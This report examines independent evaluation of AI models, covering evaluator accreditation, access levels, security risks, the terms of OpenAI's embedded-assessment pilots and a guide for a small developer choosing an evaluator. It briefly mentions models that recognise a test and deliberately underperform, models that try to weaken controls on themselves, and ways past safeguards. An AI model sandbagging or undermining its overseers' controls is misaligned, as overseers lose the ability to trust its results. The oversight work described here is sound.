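Assignment is the only one of the four remedies that directly addresses the developer's choice of evaluator, and it needs independent funding to work properly. Assignment seems worth the trouble for a model that might help with sabotage or a biological weapon. For an ordinary office chatbot, disclosing every evaluator the developer hired and forbidding payment by results would probably be enough. No remedy helps much if the developer can refuse the evaluator adequate access.

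### Should governments accredit evaluators now?

An accreditation scheme could combine several of these checks, so buyers would no longer have to investigate each firm's staff, methods, finances and records themselves.

The argument for starting accreditation now is that buyers cannot tell good evaluations from bad ones. Suppose one firm charges £20,000 to put 50 public questions to the model. Another charges £150,000 because it employs two water engineers and spends a month trying to draw out the model's full abilities. Both firms conclude that the risk is low. A developer that only wants a report to show customers will buy the cheaper one, and the careful firm may have to lower its standards or leave the market. Accreditation would remove the worst firms, or at least make the difference in quality visible. It would also make it harder for a developer to claim that it could find no qualified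 evaluator.

Opponents fear that accreditation would lock in immature methods. In a post about third-party testing, OpenAI wrote that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot, judging one answer to one question. Newer models use tools and keep track of information across many steps. If an accreditation scheme had listed approved tests during the chatbot period, accredited firms would have been left with an outdated method and an official reason to keep using it. In 2024, Ee and colleagues warned that rigid methods may quickly become obsolete and recommended that standards specify the outcome of an evaluation but not the technique.

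A checklist can also lead a good evaluator to aim lower. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues concluded that organisations which undergo an assessment only to meet a legal requirement are likely to do the minimum. The assessors may then struggle to get the cooperation they need to bring about deeper changes.

The other objection is that accreditation favours large incumbents, which can spread the cost over many clients. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of California's registry would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees covered a cost of that size in full, each auditor would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year if 50 registered, or $10,000 to $20,000 if 500 did. The state may well charge less, but even $10,000 a year would be a noticeable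 expense for the firm of 12 people and not for a large consultancy.

AB 1405 also treats accountants differently. Licensed accountants and their firms count as meeting its requirements on independence and reports if they follow their own profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. A good argument for this is that accountants have long experience of auditing internal controls, which a covered audit examines. But it lets established accountancy firms work under rules they already know, while a small AI specialist has to learn a new set of obligations.

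*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research that found that auditors lack shared standards and tools and are concentrated in well-resourced places, and that people from the Global South are underrepresented among those who assess AI's social effects. Shared standards would help the field, but a costly scheme for qualifying evaluators would make it even harder for people outside rich countries to join.

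### The British plans

In its 2025 Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap, the UK government gave priority to building a profession in AI assurance, a broad term for the testing, auditing and checking of AI. It planned to bring interested groups together to work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for practitioners, as groundwork for certifying or registering individuals later. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance technology.

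Starting with individuals has advantages in a young field. A skills framework is easier to change than an accreditation scheme, and a person can take a qualification from one firm to another. But this approach does little to ensure independence or quality control, because a well-qualified tester can still work for a firm that depends on one client or keeps poor records.

A faster route comes from Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They suggest that the AI Security Institute help to set requirements for firms that evaluate AI in sensitive areas, especially critical national infrastructure such as the water supply. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) would then certify the firms that meet them, which would give the government a list of potential suppliers and help those firms win private contracts. (The usual word for this would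 be "accredit".)

Beginning with infrastructure is sensible because a bad evaluation there could cause severe harm, and a public buyer could create enough demand to justify the cost of accreditation. The institute also has practical knowledge that UKAS lacks. But as Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge, this role would go beyond the institute's remit as a security research body and would need a political decision.

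Having the institute write the requirements could also create a new conflict of interest. They want the institute to help British companies become trusted providers and to make Inspect, its own testing platform, the industry standard. The institute would then be setting the requirements for companies it was also helping to qualify. The requirements might fit firms that use other tools badly, even if their tests were just as good. The institute could reduce this risk by describing what a test has to achieve without naming a tool, and by leaving UKAS to judge each firm.

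### What an early scheme could accredit

Much of the disagreement is about what an accreditor would examine. Standards for conflict-of-interest policies, security, record-keeping and the correct use of statistics change slowly, so an accreditor could assess these now without locking in test methods that are still developing. The right way to test an AI agent's knowledge of water plants, for example, may change within a year.

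ISO/IEC 17025 already allows for this difference to some extent. It does not prescribe particular tests, and a laboratory can develop its own method if it shows that the method suits the purpose and estimates the uncertainty of the results. The 12-person firm would therefore have to defend its choice of questions and how it marks the answers. The difficulty is finding assessors who know enough to tell a sound defence from one that only sounds plausible, and in the early years most of them would come from rival firms or from developers. California will face this problem soon, because the working groups that advise on its criteria under SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

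Accreditation would also have to expire. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argues that evaluators must keep retesting AI systems as they change. An evaluator can change almost as fast. If the firm's only two water engineers leave, it has lost its competence in the subject, even if it is still accredited. SB 813 requires the state to develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation and to review its criteria regularly, but sets no fixed term.

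Practical trials with planted faults could answer part of the objection about incumbents. If the 12-person firm finds nine of ten faults and a famous consultancy finds four, the accreditor has better evidence than either firm's publications or staff numbers could provide. A firm with no track record could also prove itself this way, especially if the government paid for the trial. The examiner would need new faults each time, since firms would soon learn the old ones. A trial can also include only the kinds of fault that someone has already thought of, so an evaluator that passes could still miss a danger nobody has seen before.

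## What access should evaluators get, and on what terms?

Even a competent and independent evaluator can draw only the conclusions that its access supports. A firm that has tried a model only on the public website can't say how the model behaved in training. Developers have good reasons to limit access, because thieves and competitors would like a model's weights and training methods. The two sides have to agree on what the evaluator will see and what it may tell others.

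### Four levels of access

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives car thieves no useful help. An evaluator could check this with four kinds of access.

| Access | What the evaluator can claim | What it can't claim |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The product refused these 200 requests this week | The model knows nothing useful to thieves |
| An interface with safeguards reduced | How much the model could help a thief who got past the safeguards | The model was doing its best in the test |
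| The model's internal workings | The model shows signs of knowing more than it wrote | The model is hiding nothing |
| The developer's documents and staff | Whether the developer tested the model properly and followed its own rules | The records are complete, or the model is safe |

An evaluator with an ordinary account could disprove the developer's claim by getting one helpful answer. But if the product refuses all 200 requests, the model may be unable to explain how to open a locked car, it may be able to but refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the requests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites research arguing that testers who see only inputs and outputs may mistake the cause of a model's behaviour.

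An interface with reduced safeguards helps evaluators tell whether a model is unable to help with a harmful task or is refusing to. The developer might provide a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. If this version also fails to help a thief after thorough capability elicitation, a thief who gets past the public version's safeguards will probably gain little. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can also check whether extra training on locksmiths' manuals would make it useful to thieves. But a model that recognises a test might deliberately give poor answers.

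An evaluator can examine the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a request, for signs that it recognised the test or had information that it left out of its output. Finding no such signs is weaker evidence than finding them, because researchers can look only for patterns they know how to detect.

Evaluators can learn what happened before they arrived by reading documents and talking to staff. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Testing the finished model could not have established the scale of that attack. However, an evaluator who can read records but not test the model can only check the developer's claims against the developer's own records.

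### What the UK institute asked for in 2024

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) is an early statement of what outside evaluators need, offered as the start of a discussion rather than as firm recommendations. The institute wanted access to the helpful-only model as well as the version for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and access to fine-tuning. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's most experienced staff, and the results of the developer's own tests so that it could compare them with its own.

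The institute needed enough time before release to test the model, check the results and report them to the developer. It planned to start with automated tests, which would take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If these revealed something worrying, more thorough tests would take another one to two weeks. The deepest assessments, with full expert red teaming and perhaps a human uplift study, would take several weeks more. Testing a model that raised concerns at every stage could therefore take more than a month.

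To gain time, the institute considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the final one. It had not worked out how similar the two would have to be.

Some of these requests have since become formal commitments. According to Hurel and colleagues, developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. But there is no common definition of "sufficient", so developers and evaluators can still disagree about what it requires.

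In 2024 the institute mainly asked what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked. Evaluators now also investigate what models do during training and inside the company. For this they need records of earlier training runs and the raw chain of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers), neither of which was on the institute's 2024 list.

### Matching access to security risks

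Hurel and colleagues carried out their study at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. They held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies. The study covers only closed models, whose weights the developer has not published.

They describe access on a scale from black-box (asking questions and reading the answers) through grey-box (seeing some of the internals and fine-tuning the model) to white-box (full access to weights, training data and documentation). They then identify seven categories of security risk:

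- model theft, which includes training a copy on the model's answers
- capability reconstruction, or learning enough about the training process to build a similar model
- model manipulation, such as planting hidden behaviour in the model
- bypassing the safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- credential compromise, such as the theft of an evaluator's password
- access persistence, when someone exploits access that should have ended

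They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of these. For each type of access, they rate a risk as high if the attack would be much harder without that access. The table shows the high ratings and some of the safeguards they suggest.

| Type of access | Risks with a high rating | Suggested safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Bypassing safeguards | A time limit on red-team access |
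| Reading the model's internals | Theft; accidental exposure | A secure environment that blocks exports |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation; bypassing safeguards; weaponisation; access persistence | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment; vetting of evaluators |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction; accidental exposure | Access only for people who need it |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Security training; a duty to report incidents |
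| Connected tools | Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise; access persistence | Hardware security keys |

Developers are responsible for the technical safeguards and share responsibility for most of the procedural and contractual ones with evaluators. The study finds that every type of access needs some protection, since even old test results can show an attacker where a model is weak.

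Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are only indicative. Most of their examples don't involve evaluators. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, but their list of safeguards has no entry for it. A simple safeguard would be to let evaluators change only a separate copy of the model, which the developer deletes afterwards.

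Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, which could expose an intruder using a stolen password. But the AI Security Institute wanted developers to guarantee that they would not log its tests. A developer that has seen the questions could train its next model to pass them. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could record who connects, when, and how much data they take, while only the evaluator keeps a record of the questions and answers.

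### The terms of an evaluation agreement

In November 2026, four organisations, including the nonprofit Transluce, agreed to assess OpenAI from the inside. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms, which illustrate most of the issues such an agreement has to settle.

**Scope** determines which questions the evaluator can answer. Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI runs on its models for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. It can use a handful of models and read selected tests, transcripts and safety documents. It may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know what it could not examine.

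**Time** limits how carefully evaluators can read the evidence. Transluce has six weeks, while six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had only six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An agreement should therefore extend the deadline if the developer provides access late.

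**Confidentiality and security** rules limit what the evaluator can take away. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a separate pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied them on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. These restrictions protect the company's code but make it harder for evaluators to use their own tools or consult colleagues.

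OpenAI can also reject individual members of Transluce's team over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Stating such grounds in the agreement helps, because a developer with an unlimited right of refusal could exclude someone for writing a critical report.

Transluce takes no **payment** from OpenAI, which avoids the usual conflict of interest, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace.

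**The right to comment** on a report before publication lets the developer correct mistakes, protect trade secrets and fix flaws before attackers read about them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is reasonable if the agreement sets a date after which the evaluator can publish. Without a deadline, the developer could hold up the report until it has replaced the model.

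**The right to publish** determines what the public learns. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to this committee, so OpenAI's managers don't necessarily make the final decision.

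A safe harbour, like the one the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended for outside researchers, can give good-faith testing legal protection. Hurel and colleagues suggest writing a safe harbour or a liability waiver into the agreement. They also suggest a duty to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within an agreed number of hours.

The agreement should specify which tests are permitted and who pays if a test harms a third party, such as a real garage whose computers an agent breaks into during a test about car theft.

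### How a veto changes a favourable result

Suppose 100 developers each claim that their model gives car thieves no useful help, and 50 of the claims are false. An evaluator detects 80% of the false claims and never rejects a true one. It writes 40 unfavourable reports and 60 favourable ones, 10 of them for models that do help thieves. If the evaluator publishes everything, readers who see a favourable report can lower their estimate of the chance that the model helps thieves from one in two to one in six.

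Now suppose that every developer can delete findings it dislikes, and does so. All 100 published reports look favourable, but 50 of them are about models that help thieves. The chance that a model with a favourable report helps thieves is still one in two, so a reader learns nothing from the report, even though the evaluator has done the same work.

If developers could instead veto whole reports, they would block the 40 unfavourable ones, but the 60 favourable ones would be as informative as before. Readers who knew about all 100 tests could treat a missing report as a warning. If the agreements kept the tests secret, nobody outside would know a report was missing. An evaluator should therefore insist on the right to announce a test and to say whether the developer blocked or changed the report, even if it can't publish every detail.

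The METR and Redwood pilot did not meet this standard. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose any redactions. The November terms are better because Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes similar terms from Apollo Research, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

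Transluce still can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. So a favourable public report from Transluce would give readers no information about those models, which outsiders have the least opportunity to check.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access, rather than testing one model once. According to thezvi, Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to bring in independent embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the researchers' September letter on independent evaluators suggested giving them the same access as a company's own safety staff.

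OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for behaviour that departs from OpenAI's intentions. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to weaken the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

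Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the analysis is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. The work is useful but resembles technical consulting more than independent oversight.

These arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and six weeks is too short to count as continuing access. Transluce and OpenAI do plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

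Access to staff is also limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read employees' Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

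As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most serious gap. An evaluator would need broad access to documents and staff to check this, and the current agreements restrict both.

OpenAI told the broadcaster that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. CNA notes that AI companies worry that embedded evaluators will take secrets to competitors. This concern justifies secure devices and the redaction of trade secrets. It is a weaker reason for an approved list of employees, because some assessors can already see source code and training data. The list also gives OpenAI influence over whose opinions assessors hear.

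Governments may require access rather than rely on voluntary pledges. California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should require embedded evaluators at companies that develop the most powerful systems.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report this, and Sinkewicz (2026) relayed its report on 1 October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. The researchers and the company disagree about the reasons.

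KJZZ reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property.

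Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her over her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. The three researchers called the stated reasons pretexts and warned that the dismissals were discouraging colleagues from speaking openly.

OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

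These accounts do not establish who is right. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI was not more specific about its reasons, and the descriptions of what the company told the researchers come from the researchers themselves. Written rules would have helped either side show whether a disclosure was permitted. An evaluation agreement can specify what employees may share with an evaluator, whom they should ask when they are unsure, and how the developer will protect those who follow the rules.

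The dismissals may affect later evaluations whichever account is true. Employees who fear for their jobs are likely to tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator may not know what they have left out.

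## How can a smaller developer choose an evaluator?

A developer with 30 staff will usually hire one evaluator for one test, and may never have hired one before, whereas OpenAI could bring in four outside organisations at once and give each a different question. The smaller firm will also normally have to pay, because it has less to offer an evaluator. Transluce worked without payment for the chance to assess one of the leading AI companies from the inside.

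Small firms also lack specialist staff. Large developers have teams that assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessment as a complement to that work. In a small firm, the outside test may be the only serious one, and the buyers may be unable to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

Experienced evaluators are also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of private specialists, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. The specialists often focus on particular risks, and the largest AI companies also want their time.

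Many small firms need an expert in the field where their product is used. Suppose a 30-person firm sells an assistant that advises heating engineers on repairing gas boilers. The main danger is advice that causes a gas or carbon monoxide leak, so the firm needs an experienced gas engineer for the test much more than an expert on biological weapons. There are plenty of gas engineers, but few have tested a language model.

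### Training a model or adapting one

If the firm trained the model itself, it has the weights, the training data and the earlier versions, and can show an evaluator whatever the test requires. But nobody else has tested the model, so the firm starts with no outside evidence.

If the firm adapted someone else's model, it can start from the original developer's test results, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested. But the evaluator may also ask about the model's original training, and the original developer has no contract with the evaluator and little reason to help a small customer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites a case from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company for data about its algorithm. The agency, which had more influence over its supplier than a firm of 30 people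 has, failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely data, and this impeded later audits.

What an evaluator can test also depends on how the firm obtained the model. If the firm downloaded published weights, an evaluator can run the original and adapted versions side by side to see what the firm's changes did. If it fine-tuned the model through the supplier's API, the evaluator can run only the tests the supplier permits, so the firm should get written permission before it asks for bids. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on them, though it protects trade secrets.

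The boiler firm fine-tuned a model with published weights on repair manuals, so it is in the easier of these two positions.

### Is there an official procedure?

No AI safety institute appears to have published a procedure for choosing an evaluator. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for evaluators themselves. The EU's AI Office has come closer, but in mid-2026 it was still gathering opinions on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators of the most advanced models should have. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the subject, planned for July.

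The six steps below therefore combine criteria from several published documents, most of them written for other purposes. No institute has endorsed the sequence. The figures for the boiler firm are invented.

### Step 1: define the claim

If the firm asks three evaluators whether its assistant is "safe", each will test something different and nobody will be able to compare the bids. The firm needs to state a claim that a test could disprove, for example:

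> When qualified engineers ask repair questions about the 40 most common boilers, fewer than 1 in 100 answers from version 3.2 of the assistant, with its manual search switched on, contain advice that could cause a leak.

This follows the advice in *Key Institutional Considerations* to fix the version, its components, the permitted uses and the users in advance, and to state what the evaluation leaves out. This claim does not cover householders trying to mend a boiler, so a good result would not justify selling the assistant to them.

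Before paying anyone, the firm should ask whether this use needs an evaluation and whether an outsider has to do it. The paper's criteria include how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much the system does without supervision, and whether existing oversight is enough. If one model screens job applicants and drafts emails, only the screening might justify an independent test. The boiler firm can check for itself whether the assistant orders the right spare parts, but the assistant's advice about gas valves deserves an outside test because a mistake could kill someone.

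A customer or regulator may already limit a smaller developer's choice of evaluator. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some overlap. The provisions for independent checks came mostly from financial supervision and data protection. For example, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires licensed financial institutions to have outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. A small firm that sells to banks should therefore ask what reviews the banks need before designing its own.

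### Step 2: decide what to test in-house

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives criteria for deciding whether government institutes, contractors, independent organisations or AI companies should develop a given evaluation. This is different from choosing a firm to run one, but the criteria also help to divide the work between a developer's staff and an outsider. The main text lists eight criteria, four about the risk and four about the method, although the abstract mentions nine. The table applies the eight to the boiler firm.

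| Criterion | The boiler firm's situation | Who should do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Two of its staff are former gas engineers | Either |
| Sensitive information | The test needs no secret material | Either |
| Urgency | Engineers already use the assistant | Staff, for the first checks |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | The firm loses sales if a test finds a fault | Outsider |
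| Access to the model | The original weights are public | Either |
| Cost | Staff can write simple questions cheaply | Staff, for simple tests |
| Expertise in the method | Nobody has tried to make a model fail | Outsider |
| Ease of checking the test | Manuals settle some answers, but others need judgement | Staff for the first kind, outsider for the second |

The last criterion partly offsets the firm's conflict of interest. If staff test whether the assistant gives the gas pressure printed in the manual, anyone can repeat the test and expose a false result. But an outsider can't easily tell whether staff were too lenient when they judged a long piece of advice "reasonably safe". The firm should therefore do the first kind of test itself and pay an outside evaluator to assess open-ended advice and to try to mislead the assistant.

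For some risks, neither a small developer nor most evaluators it could hire can do the testing. Thurnherr and colleagues concluded that government institutes should develop the test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because it could require classified information. A small developer whose model raises this concern should contact its national institute before advertising for bids, though the institute may not have the capacity to help.

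For in-house tests, the boiler firm can use two free tools from government bodies. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets a team build repeatable tests, score the answers, compare models and keep detailed logs. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, a companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations in areas such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge. The firm will have to write its own questions, but it can use Inspect to run them.

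Apollo Research replaced its own testing software with Inspect after a three-month trial, saying that some features would have taken it months to build. The institute chose to publish this testimonial, but it suggests that a firm with no software of its own could save development time. METR also builds on Inspect, so a small firm that uses it can give an outside evaluator its tests and logs in a format that some evaluators already use.

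The Engineering Playbook explains the equipment and working methods that a team needs around Inspect. It has five layers, which users can adopt separately:

- Evaluate: the framework for running tests
- Isolate: safe places to run them, with stronger containment for riskier work
- Connect: records and cost controls for requests to model providers
- Run: the researcher's machine, data and computing power
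- Scale: supercomputing for the largest models with published weights

The boiler firm could start with the first layer. It would need the second if it let the assistant run code or control equipment, and the third if its staff started paying for many requests to outside models. UK AISI says the Playbook suits even a single researcher running a first evaluation, but a firm without a programmer would still find it difficult.

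Singapore's Moonshot is probably an easier start for a firm with a finished application, because it can run the Starter Kit's tests. Inspect makes more sense for a firm that has to build unusual tests. Testing with either tool doesn't replace an independent evaluation, but the firm can fix obvious faults first so that it doesn't pay an evaluator to find them.

### Step 3: set minimum requirements

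The firm should write down its minimum requirements before it sees any bids. The qualifications in the EU's Code of Practice are a good model: expertise in the risk, experience testing models, secure handling of information and an agreement to protect trade secrets. *Key Institutional Considerations* adds that an evaluator should not sell its client advice on fixing the faults it finds, and that staff who own shares in the client should not work on the evaluation.

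These requirements should not exclude good small evaluators. According to the same paper, quality control in a small organisation may consist of detailed written methods and declarations of interest, without a separate compliance team. If the boiler firm demanded certificates that only a large consultancy could afford, it would lose some of the cheapest competent bidders.

The boiler firm should also ask whose computers the evaluator will use. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that evaluators can depend on whoever supplies their infrastructure as well as on whoever built the system. If a bidder plans to use free credits from the company that made the original model, that company could withdraw them after a bad result. Because the weights are public, the firm can ask the evaluator to rent its own machines to run the model.

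The firm settles on five requirements:

- **Competence:** the team includes a qualified gas engineer and someone who has tested language models.
- **Independence:** the evaluator owns no part of the firm, and its fee does not depend on the result.
- **Security:** it has written rules for storing and deleting the firm's data.
- **Price:** the first test costs no more than £60,000.
- **Publication:** the evaluator may publish the result, whether good or bad.

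### Finding candidates

Singapore offers the most direct help with finding an evaluator. Its Global AI Assurance Sandbox, launched in July 2025, introduces companies that build or deploy generative AI applications to specialist testers. An earlier pilot had paired 17 deployers with 16 testers by May 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation. The sandbox is international, so the boiler firm could ask to join. It covers applications, not the underlying models, so it would be less useful to a small firm that had trained a general model but had no product yet.

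Singapore also planned to accredit testing firms. The Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported in May that the programme would start by the third quarter of 2026. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) said the programme was intended to produce a list of accredited firms, which would shorten a developer's search. A developer would first need to check that the programme has started.

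A buyer would still need to examine an accredited evaluator's ownership and fees to judge its independence. The Edge Singapore reported that the programme would assess technical competence, financial sustainability and readiness to do the work, but its report did not mention independence. The financial check helps small buyers, who would struggle to recover their money if an evaluator went bankrupt halfway through a test.

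FedScoop reported that the US institute, when it was still called US AISI, had authorised Scale AI to test models on its behalf, which would give more developers access to voluntary testing. A company could test its model once and choose whether to share the results with institutes around the world. The institute's name and remit have since changed, so a developer interested in this option should ask whether the arrangement still exists.

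In the EU, small and medium-sized companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. The Code says only that the Office "may provide support or resources", so a company can't count on either. Few small firms qualify anyway. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, a group that does not include the boiler firm.

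A firm outside the Code could follow its rule for developers that find no qualified evaluator. The boiler firm could advertise for 20 business days and record whom it asked and why they declined. If nobody suitable came forward, it could allow for the added uncertainty by limiting the assistant to looking up pages in the manuals until it found someone to test the assistant's advice on gas valves.

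### Step 4: compare the bids

The boiler firm receives bids from three evaluators, Ash, Birch and Cedar. It scores each bid from 0 to 10 on five criteria and weights the criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 30% | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Independence | 20% | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Security | 15% | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Price | 20% | 9 (£28,000) | 3 (£52,000) | 8 (£35,000) |
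| Right to publish | 15% | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| **Weighted total** | | **7.45** | **6.70** | **6.85** |
| **Minimum requirements** | | Fails independence | Meets all five | Fails competence |

The firm multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Ash's total is 0.30 × 9 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.15 × 9 + 0.20 × 9 + 0.15 × 8 = 7.45.

Ash ranks first on the total, but it will receive £10,000 of its fee only if it finds the assistant safe. Cedar comes second despite having no gas engineer. Birch comes last, although it is the only bidder that meets every requirement.

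The total is misleading because it lets a strength in one area make up for a failure in another. Ash's low price and good security raise its score, but they don't make a report more believable when the evaluator earned a bonus for its conclusion. Cedar's independence doesn't help it recognise a dangerous instruction about a gas valve.

Changing the weights doesn't solve this. Suppose the firm raises the weight of independence from 20% to 30% and reduces the others in proportion. Ash, which has a reason to be lenient, falls to 6.77 and Birch rises to 6.86, but the new winner is Cedar, which scores 7.12 and doesn't understand boilers.

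The firm should first remove any bid that fails a minimum requirement and use the weighted total only to rank the rest. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly ask who is capable of developing an evaluation before asking which of them is most suitable. Once every remaining bidder is good enough, the firm can reasonably weigh a slightly stronger team against a lower price.

Before rejecting Ash and Cedar, the firm can ask them to correct their bids. Cedar could hire a gas engineer as a subcontractor, which *Key Institutional Considerations* allows as long as one organisation remains accountable for the work. If that added £8,000, Cedar would still be £9,000 cheaper than Birch. Ash could charge the same fee whatever it found. If this raised its independence score to 7, its total would be 8.45 and it should win on these criteria.

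The boiler firm may be tempted to accept Ash's original offer, because it also wants a favourable report. Giving customers the minimum requirements along with the result would make it harder to drop a requirement without customers noticing.

### Step 5: agree terms

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that an agreement cover access, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. It is about evaluators who work inside the largest developers, but a small firm can use the same four topics as a checklist for a much shorter contract.

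A firm with no experience of such contracts can use two figures from the EU Code. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the severe risks it covers. The boiler test may be simpler, but if a bidder promises a report in three days, the firm should ask what the evaluation will leave out. For a separate kind of outside research after release, the Code normally forbids signatories from delaying publication for more than 30 business days after they learn of the findings. The boiler firm could offer its evaluator the same limit, which would give its staff about six weeks to correct dangerous advice.

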